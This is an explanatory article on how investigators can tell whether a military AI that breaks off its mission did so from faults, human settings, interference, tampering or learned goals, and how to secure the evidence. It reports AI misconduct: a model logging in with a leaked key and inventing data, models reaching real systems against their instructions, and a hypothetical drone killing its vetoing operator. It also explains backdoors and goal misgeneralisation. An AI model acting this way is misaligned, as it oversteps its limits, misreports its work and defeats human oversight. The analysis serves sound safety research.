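# When a Military AI Breaks Off Its Mission: Whether Its Own Goals Explain It, and How to Find the Cause

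## What a departure is and what could cause it

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action once a person has switched it on. Navies have had such weapons since the 1970s, in the form of radar-guided guns that fire on missiles approaching a ship. For part of the work, newer systems use artificial intelligence (AI), which engineers train on examples or by trial and error instead of writing out every rule. Armed forces also use AI for tasks that don't involve firing weapons, such as searching an area with a camera.

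Any of these systems can depart from its assigned task. The cause may be a broken sensor, a mistyped coordinate, enemy jamming or sabotage at the factory. It may also be an unintended goal that the system acquired in training. The repair needed and the people to blame depend on the cause, but the system's behavior often fits several causes.

### Departures that look alike

A departure is conduct outside the task, area, targets or limits that people gave the system, whatever the cause. It need not do any damage. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) report *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) uses "accident" only for failures that cause people unintended harm. A drone that strays over empty forest and comes home has departed from its task without causing an accident. The report also points out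 that a failing system may keep functioning, but in a very altered way.

Whether conduct counts as a departure depends on whose version of the task it is compared with. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), which applies criminology to AI incidents, includes this in its definition, in which an agent departs from a rule held by a particular audience, such as the user, the developer or an outside party whose systems the agent touches. Suppose an officer orders a drone to patrol north of a river, but the operator loads a boundary that runs two kilometres south of it. If the drone flies over the south bank, it is inside the loaded boundary but outside the area the officer ordered. An investigator has to write down both versions of the task before examining the drone's conduct.

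A drone can leave its patrol area even when the boundary in the file is right. False satellite signals can shift the position it computes, so that its instruments show it still inside the area. If its radio link drops, a preset routine may send it home by the shortest route. Its tracking software may also follow a truck across the boundary if no one has written a rule to stop it there.

A drone that attacks an object not on its target list poses the same difficulty. The image-recognition model may have mistaken a tractor for a radar vehicle, the operator may have loaded last week's list, or an adversary may have disguised a decoy. If a drone flies on after a recall, jamming may have blocked the message, or the operator may have sent it on the wrong channel. The message may also have arrived, but the control software had learned to reach the target over thousands of training flights that never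 included turning back. The drone's radar track would look the same in all three recall cases.

### How each kind of system receives its task

What people "gave the system" takes a different form in different machines, and so does the place where an investigator can look it up.

A scripted autopilot receives its task as explicit rules and numbers, such as waypoints, a boundary, a minimum height, and an instruction for what to do if it loses radio contact. UNIDIR calls such systems automated because they follow prescriptive rules that permit no deviation. It contrasts them with autonomous systems, which select actions based on some assessment of their surroundings. An engineer who has the autopilot's script and sensor readings can work out what it should have done at each moment.

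A trained object detector learns from pictures to recognise certain classes of thing, and the software around it turns the recognised object into an aim point. The Swedish company Scaleout has described one such system, flown in Arctic cold on a drone called the Airolit S1, in Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026). For each camera frame the detector puts out a class, a box around the object, a confidence score and a time. The next module estimates how far away the object is from the size of the box and the known size of that class of vehicle. In its textbook form the calculation is

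distance = f × W / w

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, W the real width of the object and w its width in the image, again in pixels. A wrong label therefore does more than put the wrong name on a vehicle. If the table gives the mistaken class twice the true width, the object comes out twice as far away as it is, and the aim point moves with it. (The system averages over successive frames, which smooths out jitter but would not remove an error that every frame shares.)

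A weighted formula then scores all current detections by criteria that people can configure for the mission, and the drone pursues the object with the highest score. Engineers designed two behaviors into this system that could look like a departure to someone watching from the ground. If a higher-scoring object comes into view mid-flight, the drone can switch to it without human approval. If the drone loses sight of its target, it flies on to the target's last recorded position.

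In such a system, the task is defined by the choice of training classes, the scoring weights, the code and the day's settings, some of which change quickly. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Ukrainian developers run detectors on small, inexpensive chips and can update and retrain them as battlefield conditions change. A drone that departs from its task may therefore be running a different model from the one tested a few days earlier.

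A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what a system observes into what it does. When a policy is trained by trial and error, the learned part chooses actions as well as recognising things. During training, the system acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a score called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the network to make actions that led to high scores more likely. Designers convey what they want through the reward and the situations they choose to simulate. Because the task isn't written explicitly into the finished network, training can lead to what researchers call goal misgeneralisation, where a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

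*Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* (Singsit, 2026) reports that Saab has flown a Gripen E fighter with an AI agent controlling it in air-combat scenarios beyond visual range. Such an agent might be a single trained policy or a mixture of trained parts and scripts. An investigator would need the build records to find out which, because nobody could tell by watching the aircraft manoeuvre.

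A language-model agent is a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that receives a task in words and acts on it through software tools over many steps. TechSpot describes a closed military test in California in which the start-up Scout AI had such agents find a target and destroy it with an explosive drone. After someone entered a command phrase, a model with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) planned the mission and delegated it to models of around 10 billion parameters aboard a ground vehicle and drones. These smaller models issued their own commands to the steering and flight-control software. Each handover in such a chain is a new instruction, so a limit that a person typed at the top, such as staying west of a road, reaches the drone only if each model above it passes the limit down.

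Real weapons mix these kinds, as Scout AI's chain shows. A language model may sit on top of a detector that feeds an autopilot. Saying "the AI left its mission" then explains very little until someone has found the component whose output first went outside the limits.

### What people fixed in advance in the ALMA test

In January 2026 a small drone flew over a snow-covered test range in Sweden, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The flight was part of ALMA, the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors's programme for a cheap loitering munition, a drone that searches an area before it attacks. Scaleout supplied the onboard AI. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the reconnaissance took about 200 seconds and the whole mission under 320. No one intervened during the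 mission.

People still set the mission and the parameters for the whole exercise, and one of them pressed the button that started it. A pilot stood by with a continuous connection but did not need to use it, according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* summarises the demonstration and says the onboard logic selects targets using "mission requirements" and what the drone senses. The drone's part was therefore to recognise objects, rank them by criteria it was given, and steer to the highest-ranked one. Machines have made this kind of choice for decades. According to TechRadar, the Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radar emitters whose positions were unknown at launch.

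An inquiry would have to establish how specifically the drone's parameters defined its target. Tom's Hardware writes that they were for engaging an armoured engineering vehicle, while TechRadar reports that the drone ranked that vehicle above the other objects it found. If the parameters named the vehicle type, the ranking followed almost directly from a human choice. If they gave only general weights, the result also depended on what the drone detected that day, and the people who set the weights may not have known which object would rank highest. Had the drone struck something else, that would clearly be a departure in the first case, but in the second an inquiry would have to calculate the ranking from the weights and detections before it could tell. The public record is not detailed enough to settle which case applies. Much of it comes from Scaleout's own material, and BAE's release about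 the event, as TechRadar notes, does not mention the strike.

### Five explanations

When a system does depart, the candidate causes fall under five heads.

- A fault or an automatic routine. A part breaks, a sensor drifts or the code contains an error. Or everything works and a routine from the design stage takes over, such as the lost-link routine that makes a drone circle or fly home when its control link fails.
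- A human order or setting. Someone sent the system where it went, by mistake or on purpose. This head also takes in specification error, where the order, reward, target list or setting did not say what its authors meant.
- Interference in the field. Jamming drowns a radio or satellite signal, and spoofing replaces it with a false one. An adversary may also put out decoys or seize the control link and fly the machine.
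- A model that someone tampered with before use. Data poisoning corrupts the examples from which a model learns. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted in that way or another, that a trigger sets off, and a drone that carries one may pass every test in which the trigger does not appear.
- A learned goal. Training can leave a system steering towards some outcome across changed circumstances, whether or not its makers intended it. Where that outcome and the assigned task come apart, the system may pursue the outcome with full competence.

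Military doctrine has recognised the first four for some time. The definition of failure that UNIDIR takes from a 2012 US Department of Defense directive lists malfunctions and coding errors, human error, jamming, spoofing and decoys, and infiltration of the industrial supply chain. It does not list a learned goal. The nearest entry is "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", which doesn't specify what inside the system produced its response to the situation. The idea was circulating by 2016, though, since UNIDIR also quotes machine-learning researchers who warned of accidents from a wrongly specified objective or a careless learning process.

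More than one of the five causes can contribute to the same departure. For example, jamming might cut a drone's link and trigger a lost-link routine that sends the drone home. If the operator forgot to change "home" from last month's base, the drone might cross a border on the way. The report on that flight should include the interference, the automatic routine and the human setting. UNIDIR expects such cases because it is often unclear which component has gone wrong in complex systems with many shared connections. The five causes also don't apply equally to every machine. A learned goal requires a trained component that influences the machine's actions, so a purely scripted autopilot cannot have one.

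### Who acted, and why

Actor attribution means determining who or what performed the actions, whether the AI, an operator or an intruder. Causal explanation means determining why the actor performed them, a question that can stay open long after the actor is identified.

Interference shows why an inquiry needs to identify both the actor and the cause. If an intruder seizes the control link and steers the drone, the intruder is the actor. If the intruder only broadcasts false satellite signals, the drone's own software is still flying it, and the intruder is part of the cause. The same is true of a saboteur who planted a backdoor, perhaps years earlier and on another continent. An AI can therefore be the actor even when its goals had nothing to do with the departure.

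Lemieux and Abouzeid reviewed 18 documented incidents, nearly all from 2026 and most involving language-model agents in training or testing. They separately rated their confidence that an AI agent performed the actions and their confidence in the stated reason. Their table groups the incidents into 16 rows. The first rating is high in 13 rows, while the second is high in one, medium in seven and low in eight. The one high rating for a stated reason is for economic experiments in which pricing agents ended up colluding. It reflects their rule of calling a cause well established only where a controlled comparison or independent corroboration supports it.

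A detailed record of an AI's actions doesn't establish why it took them. An internal OpenAI model, asked for earnings data, tried disposable email addresses, searched for leaked access keys and logged in with one. It still got no data, so it invented nine values and presented them as if it had copied them from a chart. Although the steps are recorded in order, Lemieux and Abouzeid rate confidence in the attribution as high but confidence in the cause as low.

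The explanation for a departure can also change even when it is clear which system acted. In four hacking exercises, models made by the AI company Anthropic reached real computer systems after being told in their instructions that they had no internet access. Nobody at any stage doubted which models had acted. Anthropic's July 2026 report attributed the incidents mainly to how the exercises were set up and run, partly because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. By September the company had concluded that this reasoning was itself biased towards that convenient answer.

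The ratings are the judgement of two researchers, and the incidents are ones that somebody noticed and chose to publish, so the proportions can't be generalised to all AI incidents. The high attribution scores should not be applied to weapons, because they come mostly from laboratories, where the developer owns the computers and can search the logs. The one incident in the table from a system in public use, an agent's blog post attacking a software maintainer, scores low on both counts because an anonymous person was running the agent and it is uncertain how much of the work that person did. A drone over a battlefield has an operator, an enemy who may try to take control of it, and a memory chip that may not survive the impact, so investigators may spend most of their effort establishing whether the AI was in control at all.

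## What it would mean for the system's own goals to be the cause

Once investigators know that the AI was in control, someone is likely to propose that it left the task to pursue its own goals. People use "its own goals" to mean anything from a badly written scoring rule to a secret agenda. Investigators need a claim that evidence could refute, which means distinguishing what people wanted the system to do (the intended objective), what they trained it on (the training objective, usually a reward) and what it learned to pursue (the learned goal).

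Suppose an air force wants a drone that finds a radar vehicle without leaving its patrol area. In the simulator, engineers award the policy points for reaching the vehicle, but they accidentally place every vehicle at the end of a road. The policy may learn to fly to the end of the road instead of looking for the vehicle. Nobody would notice in the simulator, because both lead to the same place. On a real mission, the vehicle might be in a field and the road might cross a border, so the drone could miss the vehicle and follow the road out of its patrol area.

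The engineers in this example left the patrol boundary out of the reward, an error that *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls goal misspecification. The policy also learned to reach the end of the road, although the reward was for reaching the vehicle. This is goal misgeneralisation. The paper points out that a system can have both problems at once.

### How researchers define goal misgeneralisation

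Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it for agents that learn from a reward, which they write as R. The agent meets conditions unlike those in training and earns little reward there, because it goes on acting capably while appearing to optimise a different reward, R′. They call R′ the behavioural objective. (They call R the intended objective, because in their experiments the reward is exactly what the designers meant. For a weapon that has to be checked.)

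*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a broader definition, which covers any system that learns, with or without a reward. It requires that, in new conditions, the system is capable of the intended task but its behaviour fits some other task instead. A system counts as capable of a task if a little extra tuning would let it do the task well.

One of their examples is Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They showed it ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, each of which required the model to ask for the values of exactly two unknowns. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked what 6 was. It could do the arithmetic, but its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

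### The CoinRun experiment

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned points. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

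They then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place. It still dodged enemies and jumped obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. When they put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often.

Running to the right-hand end fits at least two goals, "move right" and "go to the wall". To tell them apart, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. Another part of the network, the critic, estimates future reward, and the algorithm uses those estimates to train the part that picks the moves. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. So one agent contained two different proxies for the coin, and an investigator who read only the critic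 would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

A replication shows that a success rate can mislead. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a similar agent in *CoinRun* on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and it collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that only moved or jumped to the right collected 55.50%, because the coin is often in the way. The researchers think the agent's small advantage could come from its skill at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level they show, it jumps against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. Several of the researchers worked on a commercial method for correcting this problem, which is a reason for more caution about the 71.70% they report for their own agent than about the baseline. Similarly, a drone that hits its assigned target on most sorties may only be following roads that often lead to its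 targets.

### What work from 2025 and 2026 adds

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) treats the 2% result more formally. It divides levels into those that distinguish the true goal from a stand-in and those that do not. The share of distinguishing levels is α in training and β in deployment. The risk is greatest when α is close to zero, and it matters most when β is close to one. In the original CoinRun training, α was zero. The road-following drone has the same problem, and an investigator with the simulator's files could estimate α by counting the runs in which the vehicle stood away from the end of a road.

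Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked at whether agents have consistent preferences in situations their training never covered. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a small maze. Twelve agents had a single target, and the other 96 had two in sequence. Each agent then faced mazes containing two objects, with 100 runs for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. Some of the colours and shapes were new to the agent.

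For each agent, the researchers used three quarters of the pairings to give every object a single score. From these scores, they correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairings. Training had never involved a choice between two rewarded objects, so the agents could easily have behaved erratically. This is good evidence that a learned goal can be a stable property of a trained network, at least in a toy maze.

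The agents with two targets kept some preference for features of the earlier one, even when the later target didn't share them. If engineers trained a weapon's policy on one task and then retrained it for another, the earlier training could cause it to depart from its mission. An inquiry with records of only the last round of training would miss that cause.

It is harder to predict which feature a network will rely on. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape generally influenced agents more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in their own maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Brown and Young have a method for predicting an agent's preferences from its training history, but they have tried it only on their own mazes.

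Sometimes people can read a policy directly instead of inferring its goal from behaviour. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a policy in the form of a decision tree, a set of if-then branches that a person can read. The policy was trained on a grid that always had the goal in the top right corner and the lava in the same place. The tree worked well enough on that grid, but anyone reading it could see that it had no general rule for finding the goal. Most policies are neural networks, which can't be read this way.

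### Broken skills and badly written rewards

A system that stops working properly in new conditions has a capability failure, which isn't evidence of any goal. Shah and colleagues show both kinds of failure in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a 3D world by following an expert bot. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot accurately around the obstacles and lost points at one sphere after another, although it could observe those losses.

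In that world, competently pursuing the wrong goal did more damage than getting stuck, which would usually have scored about zero. The two failures also look different. A drone with a capability failure might circle, stall or wander, while one following a learned goal should correct for wind, avoid obstacles and end up in the same sort of place each time. But a lost-link routine will also do all of this, so competent flying isn't enough to tell a learned goal from an automatic routine.

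A specification error can also produce competent behaviour that nobody wanted. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It learned to earn a high score by crashing round in circles, and so never finished the course.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish a misspecified reward from misgeneralisation by scoring the behaviour on the original reward. Behaviour caused by a misspecified reward scores highly, while misgeneralised behaviour scores poorly. An investigator who has the original reward function can therefore score the departing flight. If the drone flew to the end of an empty road, it would get no points for reaching a vehicle, and the reward alone couldn't explain the flight. If it crossed the border and reached a vehicle there, it would get the full ten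 points, and the missing boundary would be the likely cause. A low score doesn't prove misgeneralisation, though, because a broken sensor would lower the score too.

### Three grades of "its own goals"

The weakest version of the claim is that the system pursued its assigned task by forbidden means. A drone told to photograph a bridge, for example, might cut through closed airspace because that is the shortest route. The system chose only the route to a goal that people had set. Whether this counts as the system's own goal depends on how it was given the prohibition. If neither the reward nor the instructions covered the closed airspace, the cause is a specification error. If training penalised such shortcuts but the policy learned to avoid them only over familiar terrain, the cause is misgeneralisation.

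A stronger version is that the system pursued a stand-in, an outcome that accompanied success at the task in training but not afterward. CoinRun is a clear example. A stand-in can also start out as a means to the rewarded outcome. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect keys and use them to open chests, in an environment with twice as many chests as keys, and rewarded it only for opening chests. When they tested it with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, including those it had no use for.

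Shah and colleagues give an example closer to combat, in which an agent earned points for collecting apples, lost them when monsters hit it, and could pick up shields for protection. They trained it in episodes of only 25 steps, so monsters were almost always present. In longer tests, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did not do this. Similarly, a combat policy trained only on short engagements might keep manoeuvring defensively after the threat has gone.

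In the strongest version, the system pursued an end unrelated to its task. People usually imagine this when they hear that a weapon has "gone rogue", and it is the version ordinary training is least likely to produce. A policy that ignored the reward would have scored badly, and the algorithm would have changed it. Langosco and colleagues make a related point, that a stand-in has to be correlated with the intended objective in training. An unrelated end therefore needs some other source. Brown and Young's results suggest it could be left over from earlier training on a different task. Someone could also have planted it, which would be tampering.

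A scripted autopilot can't meet any of these grades, because nothing in it is learned. Nor can an object detector on its own, because it outputs labels and doesn't choose actions. A detector may have learned to recognise a vehicle by something incidental, such as snow in the background. That resembles misgeneralisation, but Langosco and colleagues note that in such systems it is difficult to tell a failure of goals from a failure of capability. In Scaleout's drone, described earlier, a formula that people configured selects which detected object to pursue. If that drone pursues the wrong target, investigators should check the labels and the formula before considering goals.

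A trained policy can use forbidden means or pursue a stand-in for its assigned goal. It could pursue an unrelated goal only if something like an earlier task or a saboteur had put one there. A language-model agent could in principle do all three. The OpenAI model that logged in with a leaked key to get earnings data was apparently still working on its assigned task, but by means nobody had authorised. Language models go through several kinds of training before anyone gives them a mission, so an unrelated goal may have come from one of the earlier stages.

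### A test for attributing a goal

Saying that a drone had the goal of reaching the end of a road is useful only if it helps predict what the drone does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed this standard for minds in general. He argued that we are justified in taking the "intentional stance", which means treating a system as if it had goals and beliefs, when doing so helps predict the system's behaviour. An investigation needs a stricter standard, because almost any goal can be made to fit a single flight afterwards. The goal must predict behaviour in new conditions, and do so better than rival explanations.

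MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They start with a candidate goal, written as a utility U that gives each outcome a value. They then work out how a system would act if it pursued that goal with a certain reliability and was otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision the rule is

probability of action a = exp(β × U(a)) / sum of exp(β × U) over all actions

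where U(a) is the utility to expect from action a, and β sets the reliability. When β is zero the system acts at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more and more often. The researchers choose the β that best predicts the real behaviour and measure how far the prediction beats chance. The unit is the nat, which is what a logarithm to base e gives. A gain of one nat means that the model gave the observed action about 2.7 times the probability that chance would.

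In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores ln(1/0.5), or about 0.69 nats. One that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, because the best model gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8. That model gains ln(0.8/0.5) when the mouse goes to the cheese but loses more than that when it goes the other way.

The same calculation works for a drone. Suppose it can make one of four turns at each step, and the goal "reach the end of the road" gives a probability of 0.7 to each turn it took. Random turning would give each turn a probability of 0.25. The log-probability under the goal model is higher by ln(0.7/0.25), about 1.03 nats, at each step, and by about 20.6 nats over twenty steps. The flight is therefore several hundred million times more probable under the goal model than under random turning.

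The goal model's advantage over chance is less impressive than it sounds, because nobody seriously thought the drone was turning at random. Suppose the lost-link routine would have sent the drone along the same road and gives each turn a probability of 0.9, compared with 0.7 under the goal model. The routine's advantage is ln(0.9/0.7), or about 0.25 nats per step, which makes the flight about 150 times more probable over twenty steps than it is under the goal model. The routine is then the better explanation, even though the goal model still predicts the turns far better than chance.

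Langosco and colleagues test the goal explanation against a more serious rival. For a given path on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, they calculate the probability that it came from an agent heading for some square rather than from a "device", a fixed table that turns what is directly ahead into a move. They constructed two kinds of path for the test. The probability of an agent was 0.9999 for paths that went competently to the wrong square, and 0.0674 for paths that wandered until they reached a memorised route by chance. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in large environments, and that it is hard to decide beforehand which goals are plausible.

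MacDermott and colleagues' measure depends heavily on which outcomes the investigator includes. Any policy that always acts the same way in the same situation looks perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so a high score for those actions explains nothing. If the drone was steering by a radio signal and the investigator left the signal out, the score may be misleadingly low. Goals that are easy to satisfy also leave little evidence, because many different flights would satisfy them. For example, ending up somewhere in a neighbouring country is weaker evidence of a goal than ending up at one particular hangar.

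The measure also applies only to the conditions in which the behaviour occurred, and a goal that predicts behaviour well there may predict it poorly elsewhere. The measure can't be calculated from recordings alone, because investigators have to be able to run different policies in the environment. For a weapon, they would need at least a faithful simulator.

### Why behaviour alone leaves the goal open

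Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified its central difficulty, which they called degeneracy. Many different rewards would make the same observed behaviour optimal. A reward of zero for everything is one of them, because it makes all behaviour equally good. Less trivially, a flight east along a road could fit the goal of reaching the road's end, going east, keeping the road in view of the camera or getting away from the base.

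More varied observations remove some of this ambiguity. If the road bends north, the goals "go east" and "reach the road's end" predict different flights. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that observing behaviour under the same reward in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. This is why an investigator would move the supposed target in a replay. But their result holds for one well-defined type of decision-maker, so using it means assuming that the investigator already knows how the system turns its reward into actions.

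Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They split behaviour into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into actions, and prove that any reward is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because one can always define a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour. They were writing about humans, whose planning is biased in ways nobody can fully describe, but the proof doesn't depend on the planner being human.

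Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't identify a system's goal either. If a planner competently seeks a reward, negating both the planner and the reward gives a system that seeks the opposite and is perfectly bad at getting it. This system acts in exactly the same way and takes about as long to describe. A drone that flies straight to a truck may be trying to reach the truck, or it may be trying to avoid it and choosing the worst action every time. No further test flight can distinguish these explanations, because both predict the same flight in every situation. The measure proposed by MacDermott and colleagues can't distinguish them either, since it gives equal scores to a policy that maximises a utility and one that minimises it.

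This is less of an obstacle for machines than for people, because behaviour isn't the only evidence. Engineers know what the reward was and that the algorithm strengthened actions that increased it. A policy that scored well in training on reaching trucks is very unlikely to be trying to avoid them and failing badly. That judgement depends on the training records, so an investigator without them has a much weaker case for any particular goal. An investigator who only needs to predict where the drone will fly next time doesn't yet have to choose between the two descriptions, because both lead to the same prediction.

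### Does talk of goals humanise machines?

Many engineers dislike this vocabulary. They would say that a network multiplies numbers, and that "goal" implies wishes and intentions for which there is no evidence. Even researchers who use the word can imply more than they mean. Armstrong and colleagues describe their CoinRun agent as "too afraid" to go near the monsters, and apologise for the phrase in a footnote.

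The definitions don't require any of this, though. Shah and colleagues state that theirs doesn't require an internal representation of a goal, or a "desire" to pursue one. The network that Langosco and colleagues trained on CoinRun, for example, has no memory. It receives one image at a time and outputs a move, so it can't carry a plan from one moment to the next. Yet "it moves right" correctly predicted what the network would do at a permeable wall, which it had never encountered in training, while "it goes for the coin" did not. Refusing to speak of a goal here would mean giving up a correct prediction.

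The objection is right that people tend to infer too much. If a drone has learned to fly to the ends of roads, it doesn't follow that it will hide this from its operators or resist being switched off. Those claims need separate evidence. The word "own" can also mislead. A heat-seeking missile is well described as heading for the hottest object in view, but its designers built it to do that, and calling this the missile's own goal would only distract from their decision.

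### Colonel Hamilton's drone

In 2023 a story about a US Air Force drone spread widely. As people usually tell it, Colonel Tucker Hamilton described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missiles. A human operator had the final say and sometimes refused permission. The drone then killed the operator because the operator was keeping it from earning points.

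The Air Force says no such simulation took place. *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (Demarest, 2023) quotes a spokesperson who called it "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation" and said that the colonel's comments were probably taken out of context. The story is therefore not evidence that any military AI has attacked its operator or would do so. Even as a thought experiment, it is a poor example of a machine with its own goals.

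Suppose there are ten missile sites worth ten points each, and the operator vetoes four of the strikes. A drone that obeys gets 60 points, while one that kills the operator first and then destroys every site gets 100. If the reward contains no penalty for killing the operator, the attack is the best available behaviour by the designers' own standard. Under Langosco and colleagues' rule, a high score on the training reward points to a misspecified reward, so the explanation for this departure belongs under human orders and settings. It would count as pursuing the assigned task by forbidden means, but the reward did not forbid them.

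It would be misgeneralisation if the designers had deducted, say, 1,000 points for harming the operator, and the drone had behaved well throughout training but then attacked the operator in a new situation, scoring −900. The two faults also need different repairs. A misspecified reward has to be rewritten, which is harder than it looks. If the designers only added a penalty for killing the operator, the drone could still earn the 100 points by destroying the radio mast that carries the vetoes. Misgeneralisation calls for more varied training, as in the CoinRun levels with the coin moved.

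The story also depends on the drone having been able to discover that killing the operator would stop the vetoes. A policy that learns by trial and error would have to come across this in the simulator, so someone would have had to include the operator as an object that weapons can hit and program the vetoes to stop when the operator dies. If the simulator leaves the operator out, training can't reward the attack. A language-model agent might not need the practice, since it could work out from general knowledge that a dead operator sends no vetoes.

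## Securing the evidence

Testing any of the five explanations requires records that can disappear within a day. Investigators need the reward function and the flight data to score a flight on its training reward, and the exact network that controlled the aircraft to run the policy in changed conditions.

People usually destroy such records by accident. A maintenance crew installs an update, or someone disconnects a battery to make a wreck safe. A recorder also overwrites its oldest entries when its memory is full.

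### The first hours

The first order should be for crews to leave every drone with the same software as it is, including those that behaved normally, with no updates or further flights until someone has copied the storage of at least a few. If the drone that broke off its mission burned, one of these others may hold the only surviving copy of its model. There may be little time before an update replaces that copy, since CSIS reported that Ukrainian developers can retrain their detectors as battlefield conditions change. If a commander in the middle of a battle refuses to ground the fleet, a reasonable compromise is to set aside two or three drones from the same batch and release the rest. The order should also cover servers on the ground, because many of them delete old logs on a schedule.

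If the drone comes back with its power on, investigators should next put it in a shielded enclosure, so that nobody can send it a command to wipe itself, and then copy its volatile memory, which is lost when the power goes off. This memory may hold the last camera frames, the model as loaded, and any code that an intruder ran without saving it to disk. If the drone carries a live warhead, bomb-disposal staff may have to cut the power before anyone can copy the memory, and investigators should then record the loss in their report.

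The team then has to establish exactly which model was running on the aircraft. A version name such as "detector 4.2" isn't enough, because someone may have changed the file without renaming it. The team therefore computes a cryptographic hash, a number derived from the file's entire contents, and writes it in a signed paper log. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 64 hexadecimal digits for a file of any size. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If the manufacturer later supplies a model for testing, the team can confirm that it is the same file by checking that the hashes match.

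A hash mismatch doesn't prove tampering. Engineers often compress a network to fit a small chip, and the compressed file has a different hash from the original. The file on the disk may also differ from the one that was running, for example if an update had arrived but not yet loaded, which is another reason to copy the memory first.

The table lists the rest of the evidence, with the explanations that depend on each item.

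| Evidence | What to save | What investigators can't test without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sister drones | Storage copies from several drones with the same software | A tampered model, if the departed drone's own storage burned |
| Volatile memory | Running programs, open connections, the loaded model, the last frames | Interference by an intruder whose code never reached the disk |
| Model file | The exact file that flew, and its hash | A tampered model or a learned goal, since another version may behave differently |
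| Sensor inputs | Raw camera, satellite-receiver and motion-sensor data | Interference by spoofing or decoys, and sensor faults |
| Random seeds and settings | Seeds, software versions, chip type | A fault or an intruder behind a command that the model did not produce |
| Mission file | The order as the commander gave it, and the file as loaded | A human order or setting, including a specification error |
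| Operator console | Key presses, screen contents, messages, voice recordings | An operator's mistake or deliberate order |
| Radio traffic | Logs from both ends of the link, and recordings by other receivers | Jamming, a hijacked link, or a lost-link routine |
| Maintenance records | Repairs, replaced parts, updates, names of people with access | A mechanical fault, or tampering after delivery |
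| Training records | Reward code, simulator files, data sources, earlier rounds of training | A learned goal or data poisoning |

A random seed is the starting number from which a program generates its random choices. Given the same seed, inputs, software and chip, a replay should produce nearly the same commands. If the drone's log contains a hard left turn and the replay doesn't, something other than the model may have sent that command. Without the seed, the difference could be chance. Investigators could still run the mission a thousand times and count the left turns, which would reveal a tendency but wouldn't reconstruct that flight. (Some deployed policies make no random choices, and for them the seed doesn't matter.)

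Each of these records was timestamped by a different clock, and the team should note how much each clock differs from a reference clock before anyone resets it. Suppose the drone's clock is five seconds slow and a ground receiver's clock is accurate. If the drone logs its turn at 14:03:08 and the receiver logs the start of jamming at 14:03:10, the uncorrected times would seem to rule out jamming as the cause. The drone actually turned at 14:03:13, three seconds after the jamming began.

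Investigators also need a chain of custody, a written record of who held each item, when, and what they did with it. They copy each storage chip, compute a hash of the copy, lock the original away and work from the copy. Whoever receives the copy computes the hash again to check that the data hasn't changed. A gap in the custody record makes it hard to refute an accusation that someone planted evidence, even if nobody did.

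Some evidence exists only in people's memories. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes how investigators combine recorder data with organisations' documents and in-depth interviews, for instance with a pilot or a maintenance engineer. It makes sense to interview a drone's operator before showing them any recording, because people easily mistake what they have just watched for what they remember.

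### What a language-model agent's records can test

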